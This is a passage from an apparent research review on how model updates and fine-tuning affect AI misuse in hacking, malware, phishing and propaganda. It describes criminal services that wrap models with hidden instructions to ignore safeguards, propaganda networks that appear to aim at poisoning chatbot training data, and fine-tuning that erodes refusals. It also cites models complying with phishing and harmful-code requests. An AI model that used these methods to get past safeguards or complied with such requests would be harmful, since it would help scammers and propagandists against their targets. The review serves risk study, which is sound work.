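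Training made the model better at using skills it already had, without adding facts it lacked, which roughly fits the "wrapper" account of fine-tuning. With eight hours on one high-end chip, at a cost of less than $36, the researchers raised the success rate by more than 40% from a baseline of 58%. The largest improvement came from having the model rewrite its own prompt after each failure, rather than from training.

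Prompt rewriting needs a target that the attacker can try repeatedly, such as a program on the attacker's own computer. A login page that locks after a few wrong passwords does not allow that. Training the model beforehand is more useful against targets that limit attempts, because the attacker may get only one chance. A test that allows unlimited retries can therefore understate how much training helps with attacks on live systems.

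Other teams have reported large gains in narrow skills, according to a survey of the field by Mayoral-Vilches. In one project, reinforcement learning on code-breaking puzzles raised Llama 3.1 8B's success rate from 35% to 88% when it was given eight attempts at each puzzle. In another, a model with only 4 billion weights was trained on 1,000 worked examples and then on tasks that were marked automatically. After training, it gained administrator-level control of Linux test machines in 95.8% of cases, close to the rate of Claude Opus 4.6, a much more general model. A third project used a language model to turn published solutions to capture-the-flag tasks into simulated hacking sessions. Training on those sessions raised scores by 13.1 percentage points across three sets of tasks.

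Skills learned this way can be fragile. The same survey cites an experiment across 16 practice environments in which small changes to the interface made agents trained on recorded sessions do much worse but had little effect on models without that training. High scores on 12 Linux scenarios may not carry over to a company's network.

### Why the results differ

The three main practice experiments differed in several ways at once.

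| | Wallace and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | gpt-oss, about 120 billion weights | Qwen 3.5, 397 billion weights | Qwen2.5 Coder, 32 billion weights |
| Training material | 264 competition tasks | A teacher's checked solutions to real software flaws | 33 of the model's own solutions |
| Test | Harder tasks than those in training | The same type of task as in training | Other tasks from the same competition |
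| Result | Slight gain, within the margin of error | 29.6% to 58.1% | Consistent gain |

How closely each test matched the training probably explains much of the difference in results. OpenAI trained its model on easier competition tasks and tested it on harder, professional ones. The other two teams tested their models on the kind of task they had trained on, and a narrow test like that can reveal a gain that would be hard to see on a broader or harder one.

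The starting models also had different amounts of room to improve. OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning on agent tasks. Qwen 3.5 scored well below similar open models on CyberGym, which suggests that it had unused potential for this work. Its larger size may also have helped it learn.

A stronger teacher alone does not seem to be enough, because OpenAI fine-tuned on a stronger model's solutions and saw little improvement. The CyberFactory solutions came from a teacher with a consistent written method and covered real software, which may have made them more useful. There may also have been many more of them, but Yang and colleagues do not give the number. None of the teams varied one factor while holding the rest constant, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

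For routine updates, the most important difference is between a vulnerability record, which a crawler can collect, and an exercise built from it. CyberFactory also required working copies of the software, an automatic check and a capable teacher, and its final round of training ran on 256 chips. A developer who only adds the same records to a web refresh should not expect a comparable gain.

That distinction may matter less as developers train on records of what agents do. Mayoral-Vilches collected 230,935 logs over fourteen months from people using language models for security work through one tool, and classed 36.4% of the prompts as offensive. Logs like these include commands, errors and corrections as well as text. Training a model on them could teach it practical hacking skills, even if the developer thinks of the logs as ordinary user data.

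### Frontier models in 2026

The sharpest recent rise in hacking ability is also the hardest to attribute to new data. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, tests them on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to defeat the institute's small, weakly defended network. The institute reported on December 1, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that both of these OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network unaided in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded.

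The institute had hardened this network and had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Some conditions favoured the models: their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Even allowing for those advantages, the results leave little doubt that hacking ability has grown since 2025, when every model that Wallace and colleagues tried scored zero without hints on OpenAI's simulated networks.

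The institute compared finished models, and a successor model can differ from its predecessor in many ways besides newer web data. To isolate the effect of that data, a tester would need to compare two copies of the same model, only one of them trained on the new pages.

Other evidence favours practice and general improvement as the main causes. Both OpenAI models did original security research during the test, so recalling published flaws cannot fully explain their performance. CyberFactory showed that practice can produce a large gain without another web crawl. In Li and colleagues' experiment, eleven years of new web pages barely changed the general ability of small models. Recent documentation may still have helped the OpenAI models understand the software on the network, but nobody has measured how much.

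### Models for sale to criminals

Criminals would have a strong reason to train a model on malware if doing so made it much better at writing malware, and several claim to have done it. The best known is the creator of WormGPT, which appeared on an underground forum in mid-2023. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, WormGPT was reportedly a version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. Its creator claimed to have fine-tuned it on malware-related data, allegedly including malicious code, accounts of how attacks worked and phishing templates. The creator closed the service within months, blaming bad publicity.

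Later products with the same name seem to have had less training behind them. Simonovich (2025), in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, identified the commercial models inside two of them as xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral. The research team said the first product "appears to be a wrapper on top of Grok" (quoted in The Record, *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*). Its seller had written hidden instructions for Grok to ignore its safeguards. Customers were paying to get around the safeguards, and any hacking ability came from the original model.

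*Malla* (Lin, 2024), an academic study of such services, had already described the same business model. The seller misuses a public model or uses one that does not refuse requests, puts it behind a website and advertises it on underground markets.

More recent sellers make bolder claims, with little to support them:

- The makers of WormGPT 4, on sale since September 2025 for $50 a month, will neither confirm nor deny that they trained a model, according to Unit 42.
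- KawaiiGPT is free, and its makers call it custom-built, which Unit 42 did not confirm.
- The developer of Xanthorox claims to use custom-built models trained on the latest data, as Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* reports.
- The operator of MessiahGPT claims to have trained it on dark-web archives, leaked documents and unrestricted manuals.

Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) describes an underground market in which sellers advertise AI tools in increasingly professional ways. But Trellix's researchers could not verify the operator's claims about the model behind one AI service, MessiahGPT, or its abilities, according to eSecurity Planet's *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware*. Sellers have an obvious reason to exaggerate, since a custom model sounds more valuable than a set of instructions for someone else's model.

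In a test by Unit 42, WormGPT 4 produced a ransom note and a working script that encrypted a victim's PDF files. The analysts called the script rudimentary. Output like this shows that the service complies with criminal requests. Showing whether special training had added any ability would require comparing the service with a helpful-only version of the underlying model.

WhiteRabbitNeo, a legal family of models tuned for offensive security and lacking the usual refusals, offers a partial comparison. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* reports that it readily writes attack tools and phishing emails. But when Kassianik and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter version their four security quizzes, it scored within a percentage point of the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B on each, so the tuning had added almost nothing to its measured knowledge. The quizzes may have missed a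 gain in practical skill, for the same reasons as with Foundation-Sec-8B.

Repackaged open models were also bad at hacking until recently. Between February and April 2025, Forescout, another security company, tested more than 50 models on finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. The 16 open-source models performed poorly on every task. Kimi K2.7's CyberGym score suggests that open models have improved much since then. A criminal service can now become more capable just by switching to a newer model.

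### AI-linked malware on real computers

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 malware samples with some connection to AI. Only 12 had appeared on customers' computers running the company's security software. Most of the rest were demonstrations, research code and samples that companies had used to test their defences. Some contained debugging messages that a real attacker would have removed, or demanded payment to an address from which nobody could collect the money.

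The definition of AI-linked malware was broad enough to include ordinary malware that used the name of an AI product to attract victims. The most widespread of the 12 samples was a fake recipe application, which reached more than 50 organisations. Most of the 12 were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that several research groups believe was written partly with a language model. Its developers produced seven versions in six days, which Unit 42 takes as a sign of AI assistance. If Unit 42 is right, the model saved the developers time, though it may not have improved the malware.

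The company's software detected all 12, and the analysts conclude that AI had changed how people wrote the code but not how it behaved on a computer. Arctic Wolf, a competing security company, found that 39% of the AI-assisted samples it analysed had evaded every antivirus program that looks for known code. Both findings can be true because newly written code has no known signature, but security software can still detect it when it starts encrypting files.

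These counts are weak evidence about current models. Unit 42 published its analysis in August 2026, but its data from customers' computers end in June 2025, before any of 2026's new models existed. The data also cover only one company's customers and exclude malware whose authors used AI without leaving a trace. The counts do show that publicly available examples greatly overstated how much AI-linked malware was reaching those customers at the time.

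A substantial share of the files in Arctic Wolf's sample had names beginning with "DeepSeek", the Chinese company whose R1 model became available to download in January 2025. File names are weak evidence of where code came from. But R1 is a general-purpose model, so if the names are accurate, many malware authors did not need a model trained on malware.

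## Phishing and disinformation

Measuring how well a model writes phishing emails or propaganda takes human participants, because success depends on whether people click the link or believe the claim. This makes experiments slow and expensive. In a hacking exercise, by contrast, a program can check whether the model has found the hidden string. General-purpose models also already write persuasive text well. Their training data contain vast amounts of advertising, correspondence and political argument, so fine-tuning on new web data has less room to improve them here than in hacking.

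New data could still teach a model the slang of a particular group, personal details about a target, or current events, such as a new tax refund that a scammer can mention. It could also make the model more persuasive in general. But a user can supply the first three by pasting sample posts, a target's public profile or a news story into the prompt. In 2020, McGuffie and Newhouse needed only a few sample texts to make GPT-3 answer like a believer in QAnon. Any gain from training over prompting is therefore most likely to come from general persuasive skill.

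### Phishing trials

No published trial appears to have compared phishing emails written by a model before and after an update. An ideal trial would send similar people emails written by humans, by the original model and by the updated model, then count the clicks. Some earlier trials compared AI-written emails with traditional ones, including in simulated attacks on employees of three organisations. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) describes the evidence on the persuasiveness of AI phishing as mixed.

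In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen recruited 108 older volunteers through a seniors' community and a computer club in California and sent each of them one to three AI-written emails. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked on a link. The volunteers knew they had joined a study about emails, which may have made them more careful than usual. The trial included no human-written emails, so it does not show whether the models did better or worse than an ordinary scammer.

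The 91 emails from Meta's models drew 8 clicks, the 83 from Grok drew 3 and the 22 from Claude drew 1. The 73 emails from DeepSeek and GPT drew none. With so few clicks, these figures are a poor guide to which model writes the best phishing emails. The emails also used different templates, so the offer of free coffee in one of Meta's may have mattered as much as the model that wrote it.

The low click rate is also one reason a trial of an update would be difficult. About 4.5% of the emails in this study drew a click. If an update raised that rate by half, to 6.75%, researchers would need to send roughly 1,600 emails from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

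Heiding and Lermen also tested whether models would comply with harmful requests, sending 40 to each of six models. Claude and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. The other four each complied with at least one of the four types of request at least 70% of the time. Some requests did not mention fraud, such as one for a message from a grandchild in distress who needs money quickly. A fraudulent message can be identical to an honest one, so refusal training is a weaker barrier to phishing than to malware.

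Personal details seem to make phishing more convincing. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) tested emails that a model wrote using people's public social media data. Participants found them less suspicious than real phishing emails collected by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. Among the 35 AI-written emails, the more personalised ones tended to seem less suspicious (correlation −0.49). Personalisation was weak in seven of the ten most suspicious emails and in two of the ten least suspicious.

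These results come from ratings, and actual click rates may be higher or lower. The comparison with real phishing is also confounded, because the collected emails were presumably not tailored to the participants. The personal details came from data that the attacker gathered before writing. Training a model on last year's social media posts would be a slow and unreliable way to get the same information about one person.

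Scammers already benefit from ordinary models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes groups that used ChatGPT to write messages that might be more engaging and sound less like a non-native speaker's. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) adds that offenders increasingly appear to use several companies' models. An update to one model therefore increases their capacity for harm only if it outperforms both its earlier version and the competing models they can use.

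### Measuring political persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied political persuasion on a far larger scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, running three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers compared these final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

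A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained. The table shows how several changes to a model or its use affected persuasion and accuracy.

| Change | Persuasion (percentage points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 release of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 release | +3.50 | −12.53 |
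| A second model chooses the most persuasive reply (Llama models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | +2.29 | −16 for the newer GPT-4o |
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | +1.59 | Higher in models with the same later training |
| Personalisation | +0.43 | Not reported |
| Supervised fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |

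The comparison between the two releases of GPT-4o comes closest to directly testing an update. Hackenburg and colleagues treat them as the same size, differing only in OpenAI's later training. The newer release gained 3.5 points, more than the 3.19 they would expect from a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. This supports the second and third premises, at least when the earlier model is the baseline.

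However, outsiders cannot see what OpenAI changed, and the gain may have had nothing to do with newer web pages. The newer release's advantage was greatest when the prompt told the models to use facts and evidence. With that prompt, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. The update probably changed how the model used information more than how much information it contained.

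The additional claims were also less reliable. Only 62% of the newer release's claims were accurate with the facts-and-evidence prompt, compared with 78% with other prompts. Across the experiments, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but false claims were no more persuasive than true ones. When the researchers told a large Llama model to fabricate information, it made more false claims without becoming significantly more persuasive. The errors therefore seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. A developer who trains a model to be persuasive could unintentionally make it less truthful.

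The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

Personalisation added less than one point in every version tested. *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) reports that a companion study in *Nature* also found that chatbots persuaded people more with large amounts of information than with tailored arguments. Personal details may matter more in phishing than in political persuasion because they make the sender seem genuine, which a political argument doesn't require.

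Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with real campaign advertisements. In August 2025, conversations with four chatbots raised support for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by an average of 20.3 percentage points, while a video advertisement raised it by 13.5 points. An earlier study in a similar setting, using Claude 3.5, had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. Chen and colleagues conclude that progress in general ability has made models substantially more persuasive.

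That conclusion is stronger than the experiment can support. The models differed in far more than general ability, and the format favoured the chatbots. The video lasted at most a minute, while the typical chatbot wrote 614 words in a seven-turn conversation and could respond to objections.

The facts-and-evidence prompt also worked less well than Hackenburg and colleagues had found. It reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points and raised the other three models' effects by less than 2 points each. The best prompt evidently depends on the model. A tester who uses only one prompt to compare a model before and after an update could therefore mistake a change in which prompt works best for a change in the model's ability.

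Every chatbot in this experiment agreed to argue its assigned side in every conversation, so willingness hardly mattered. Their agreement is unsurprising, since campaigners and students often ask for political arguments.

### Why persuasion training differs from more web text

Continued pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a text, whether or not the text persuaded anyone. A web crawl contains both successful and failed propaganda, usually without any sign of which is which. The model can learn the style and claims of both, but the training does not directly favor propaganda that worked.

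Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model, which scores another model's replies, on 56,283 conversations in which they had measured how far each person's opinion moved. During a new conversation, a chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. The chatbot's weights did not change, so the gain in persuasiveness came from selecting among replies it could already write.

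Their supervised fine-tuning was closer to an ordinary update. They trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, but this made no significant difference to persuasion. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg says that fine-tuning can make very small models as persuasive as massive ones. In the experiments, however, that gain came from the reward model, which raised the persuasive effect of an 8-billion-weight Llama from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 release of GPT-4o.

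That is a large improvement for someone limited to a small open model. The gain is much smaller for someone who can already use GPT-4o, although a private model avoids OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring. The same method added only 0.63 points on average on commercial models that their developers had already trained extensively.

The web contains some clues about which messages work. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier project by Singh and colleagues, who collected 180 million promotional tweets. They found 1.57 million pairs by the same author that were similar in content and posted around the same time, but received very different numbers of likes. They trained one model to explain the differences and used its explanations to train a smaller model, which surpassed GPT-4 at making text more persuasive.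 Likes are a better measure of popularity than of changed minds, but the project suggests that web data can teach persuasion if someone first sorts it by results.

In their own experiment, Dalmiere and colleagues trained a small Llama model on conspiracy websites. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train it on persuasive arguments, and finally trained it on pairs of arguments in which one had changed opinions more than the other. On ten political questions, 835 people in the United States read either neutral texts or texts written by GPT-4 or one of the three resulting versions of the Llama model.

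The version trained on arguments changed opinions by 0.30 standard deviations more than the version trained only on conspiracy pages. The final round of training added almost nothing (0.03). No group read texts by the model as it was before the conspiracy training, so the experiment does not show whether those pages made it more persuasive. The researchers had started with a version whose refusals someone had already tried to remove, but it still refused instructions to make text more persuasive until they trained it on the conspiracy pages. In this case, raw web text made the model more willing to comply, and the measured increase in ability came from training aimed at persuasion.

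Supervised fine-tuning therefore helped in Dalmiere and colleagues' experiment but not in Hackenburg and colleagues'. One possible reason is that Hackenburg and colleagues began with models that already held conversations and followed instructions to persuade, while Dalmiere and colleagues began with a model that had just been trained on conspiracy pages and may have had more room to improve. In Dalmiere and colleagues' experiment, which was the smaller of the two, GPT-4's texts changed opinions no more than the neutral texts did, although other studies have found that GPT-4 can persuade people. The gain that experiment measured from fine-tuning needs confirmation in a larger trial.

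### Propagandists with their own models

CopyCop, a Russian influence network, has moved from commercial chatbots to models on its own servers. It runs hundreds of websites that pose as local news outlets, political parties and fact-checkers. In 2024 some of its articles still contained remarks from the chatbot that had rewritten them. The Next Web (2024) quotes one that ended with a note that the model had left out the "cynical tone" and biased context its user had requested.

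Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) concludes that the CopyCop network had very likely switched to uncensored versions of Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model. Russian military intelligence reportedly helped pay for the servers. John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who very likely operates the network's websites, said he had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune Western models on.

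It is less clear whether he ever did so. Recorded Future's *Inside the CopyCop Playbook* describes the models as fine-tuned on Russian state media, but the company's detailed report gives evidence only of the request. It does not compare the output with an ordinary Llama model's, so it cannot show that any fine-tuning improved the propaganda.

The switch gave CopyCop a model that refuses fewer requests but may be less capable. Recorded Future's analysts think the uncensored models make it harder for the network to avoid mistakes, because removing refusals can weaken a model's ability to follow instructions. The websites published several passages of model output containing complaints about unclear text or explanations of the model's instructions.

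One of these passages, in an article from February 2025, gave the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023. Models are often wrong about their own cutoff dates, but Llama 3 came out in 2024 and could not have learned 2025's news in its original training. It could still write propaganda about recent events because the operators gave it recent articles to rewrite, so this kind of work does not require an up-to-date model.

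The new model also did not transform the network's methods. CopyCop created at least 300 websites in 2025, but Recorded Future describes its improvements as marginal. Its most successful stories include deepfakes and fake interviews with whistleblowers, which pro-Russian influencers spread on social media.

### Campaigns that used ChatGPT

An ordinary chatbot was enough for the widest-reaching campaign that OpenAI had disrupted by October 2026. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the campaign's Russian operators ran a sham research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. The operators also said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement killed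 Poles and Jews in the Second World War. After a Polish news report about one event, a member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

OpenAI gave the campaign the second-highest rating on a scale of how far influence operations spread. But the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and AI-generated fakes were a minority of their work, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). They also claimed credit for events they had not caused, so their reports are a poor measure of their success.

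A second campaign, from Iran, relied more heavily on AI writing. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitch them to editors. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that the language seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets. He thought a similar Iranian operation would have struggled to achieve this a few years earlier. The operators' social media comments attracted little engagement.

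The Iranian articles are better evidence of a gain from AI than the Russian reports, but that gain is measured against a time before good chatbots. To increase harmful capacity, an updated model would have to improve on last year's chatbot, which could also write polished English. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reports that OpenAI found AI made both groups more efficient and their language more fluent, but that their methods largely resembled those from before generative AI.

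In both the CopyCop and OpenAI cases, the material's reach depended heavily on influencers, editors and real organisations that passed it on. A better model might not have changed that. But OpenAI can observe only its own users, so its reports cannot show how many propagandists run private models or how well those models work.

Refusals also blocked only some of the requests made for influence operations. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT would not help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. Requests to tidy up an internal report or correct an article's English are much harder to recognise as harmful.

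### Propaganda aimed at chatbots

A chatbot can also spread disinformation without being asked to, by repeating a false story to someone who wanted an honest answer. This is a failure of accuracy, not a willingness to help propagandists. Some propaganda networks seem to be trying to cause such failures.

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It produces no original content, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, argued in February 2025 that the network's real audience was probably AI models. The nonprofit's researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

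This purpose is not stated on the websites, but Dougan has been more open about it. At a Moscow round table in January 2025, he complained that no good models existed for amplifying Russian news and called for training AI "from the Russian perspective". Recorded Future takes his remarks as a sign that Russian influence actors now openly intend to poison language models.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33.55% of responses, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no answer in 18.22%, according to infoDOCKET's *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

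*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) disputes NewsGuard's explanation. In the researchers' small test, chatbots made false claims in only 5% of responses. Their Al Jazeera article, *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*, adds that 8% of responses mentioned Pravda websites, mostly to debunk them. The researchers and NewsGuard used different prompts, which probably accounts for part of the gap between 5% and NewsGuard's 33%.

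Most of the Pravda references came up on subjects that mainstream outlets had barely covered, such as alleged NATO facilities in particular Ukrainian towns. Researchers call such a gap a data void. A chatbot that searches the web for a little-known town may find only propaganda. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if the network had successfully groomed the models, its influence would also appear on widely covered subjects, such as the false story about American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine.

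That argument is weaker than it seems, because propaganda would also make up most of the training text on an obscure subject, while accurate reports would outnumber it on a famous one. Whether the errors come from web search or from training data, we would therefore expect more of them on subjects with little coverage. Asking the same questions with web search turned off would help to separate the two explanations, since any false story that remained would have to come from the model's weights.

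The Pravda network has probably published enough for a model to learn its stories. Sadeghi, who co-wrote the NewsGuard audit, says the network has published millions of articles. A few hundred copies of a text may be enough for a small model to learn its facts in a modest update. But many of the network's articles are copies, and developers often remove duplicates before training.

Sadeghi defines grooming broadly enough to include material that chatbots find through search. Both sides can therefore agree that propaganda reaches chatbots through the web while disagreeing about whether it also changes the models. The remedy depends on the answer. If search is the cause, a developer can block the websites immediately, and skipping an update would not help. Blocking the websites will not remove propaganda that is already in the weights.

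Learning a false story adds little to a model's ability to write disinformation on request, because a propagandist who wants an article about an imaginary NATO base can put the story in the prompt. The people most at risk are those who ask the model about the town in good faith and have no other source to check.

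## Why updated models refuse less

The fourth premise is that an updated model complies with harmful requests. Refusal training is meant to prevent this, but an update often weakens it even when the new data contains nothing harmful. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) reported that fine-tuning on harmless data could make models more likely to answer harmful requests. Later experiments have measured the effect with several kinds of data. Researchers disagree about the cause but have found ways to prevent most of the weakening, so how much more willing an updated model is to comply depends heavily on what the developer does during and after training.

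### Harmless questions about telecommunications

Telecom companies fine-tune models to answer questions about network standards. In *SafeCOMM*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three chat models on 600,000 questions and answers about telecom standards and engineering. They then tested the models with DirectHarm, a general set of harmful requests, and TeleHarm, their own set of 125 harmful requests about telecom networks. Another language model judged which answers were unsafe.

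| Model | Telecom accuracy | Unsafe answers on DirectHarm | Unsafe answers on TeleHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 29.0% → 38.7% | 5.0% → 36.7% | 2.3% → 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7% → 47.6% | 11.3% → 27.0% | 5.5% → 22.0% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 34.7% → 48.8% | 18.2% → 34.5% | 7.0% → 26.0% |

Elsewhere the paper gives Llama 2's starting rate on DirectHarm as 2.0%, but the rise is large either way.

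A much smaller update also weakened refusals. The team trained Llama 2 on four-fifths of an 80-question dataset and kept the rest for testing. This raised its rate of unsafe answers on DirectHarm to 12.9%, about the same as training on a dataset of 8,000 questions (12.3%).

These percentages measure willingness, so they don't show whether a model that has learned more about telecom networks also gives better advice on sabotaging them.

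Djuhera and colleagues found much higher rates of unsafe answers in two public telecom models that another team had made with continued pretraining. The telecom version of Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 78.2% of DirectHarm requests, compared with 12.2% for the original. On HexPhi, another general set of harmful requests, the telecom version of Gemma 2B gave unsafe answers 88.5% of the time, up from 3.0% for the original.

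The telecom documents do not explain all of this. Developers usually apply continued pretraining to a base model, which has no refusal training to lose. The other team then taught its models to hold conversations using a dataset with no explicit safety examples, and Djuhera and colleagues attribute the high rates mainly to that omission.

### Security data

Fine-tuning on security data could raise both a model's ability to produce harmful content and its willingness to do so. In *CyberLLMInstruct*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) assembled 54,928 instructions and answers about malware, phishing and other attacks, and fine-tuned seven open-weight models on them. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the 10,000-question CyberMetric quiz rose from 71.3% to 88.5%. Its score for resisting prompt injection, where an attacker's input overrides the model's instructions, fell from 0.95 to 0.15 out of 1. All seven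 models improved on the quiz and became less resistant to attack.

The gains in knowledge are less certain than the losses in resistance. Phi 3 Mini started at 4.8% on the multiple-choice quiz, well below chance, so it was probably failing to answer in the expected format. Yu and colleagues measured 85.6% on CyberMetric for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct before any extra training, which suggests that some of Llama 3.1's gain may also have come from better formatting.

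The dataset deliberately included malicious material, so this experiment does not test harmless data. However, a follow-up by the same team, *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025), suggests that the style of the answers matters as well as their subject. The team tested four models with a different tool. Fine-tuning on the original dataset raised Mistral 7B's failure rate against prompt injection from 9.1% to 68.7%.

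The researchers then had DeepSeek-R1 rewrite every example to add warnings about misuse, legal limits and defensive uses, while keeping the technical content. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of Mistral 7B on the rewritten examples, its failure rate was 6.3%, lower than before fine-tuning. The other three models showed the same pattern.

The rewriting worked less well against misinformation, a category that includes accepting false statements and inventing software packages. Mistral's failure rate in this category was 16.0% before the training, 74.6% after training on the original examples and 20.8% after training on the rewritten ones. The paper reports no knowledge scores for the models trained on rewritten examples, so the added warnings may have reduced what those models learned about security.

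### Posts from Twitter/X

Training on raw social media posts is closer to a web refresh than training on questions and answers is. In the "brain rot" experiment described earlier, Xing and colleagues used a control group to separate the effect of junk posts from the effect of extra training.

The first comparison defined junk by length and popularity, and in the second, GPT-4o-mini sorted posts into high quality and junk. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The risk score comes from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and a higher score means more compliance with those requests. The version not trained on any posts also received the brief supervised fine-tuning.

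| Posts used in training | AdvBench risk (0–100) | Science questions with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 77.2% |
| Long and unpopular (control) | 68.0 | 72.1% |
| Short and very popular (junk) | 88.8 | 57.2% |
| Judged high quality (control) | 83.8 | 76.6% |
| Judged junk (junk) | 84.4 | 67.7% |

Training on short, popular posts also damaged the model's reasoning, so its usable harmful output would rise less than its compliance with harmful requests, and could fall on tasks that need careful reasoning.

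Training on the posts that GPT-4o-mini judged to be high quality raised the risk score by 22.4 points, almost as much as training on the junk did, but left reasoning nearly unchanged. These posts are more worrying for a developer than the junk, because a developer who removed low-quality posts and then checked only general ability would miss the increase in risk.

The length of the posts affected risk more than their popularity did. Among models trained on posts selected by length alone, the risk score was 61.2 for long posts and 89.8 for short ones. Selecting by popularity alone changed the score by only 6.4 points, but it reduced reasoning more than selecting by length did. Different features of the same text can therefore affect a model's willingness to produce harmful content and its competence.

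The comparison by length and popularity used only about 1.2 million tokens per group, and a web refresh contains far more text and far more variety. The figures also come from a single model. Its risk score started high, at 61.4, perhaps because the brief fine-tuning had weakened its refusals before it was trained on any posts.

### Forgetting how to refuse

One explanation is that catastrophic forgetting affects refusals as well as facts. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treated refusing as an earlier task that later training could overwrite. They used 10,000 examples to teach Llama 2 7B to refuse, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that sounded dangerous. They then fine-tuned the model on one of three ordinary tasks and measured the average attack success rate across three sets of harmful requests.

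The rate was 66.0% after training on mathematics problems and 46.4% after Python programming, but only 6.2% after labelling film reviews as positive or negative. Reminding the model of its refusals during training kept the rate below 1% on all three tasks.

This is what we would expect if forgetting were the cause, but it does not prove that it is. Practising refusals would also help if the new training had taught the model a general habit of doing whatever the user asked.

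### Recognising harm but complying anyway

A model may still detect that a request is harmful after it has stopped refusing. Tian, Li and colleagues tested this in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) by fine-tuning three models on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using only each model's internal activity.

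In the later layers, the probes scored above 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and fine-tuning barely changed their scores. Yet the fine-tuned models complied with 97% to 98% of requests in a harmful-code test. They still held the information needed to recognise harm, but it no longer led them to refuse.

The team trained a new probe for each version of each model, so the result does not show that the original safety mechanism survived. The result also comes from deliberately harmful training, which may work differently from a harmless update. But it is consistent with OpenAI's helpful-only gpt-oss, which lost its refusals but kept its general ability.

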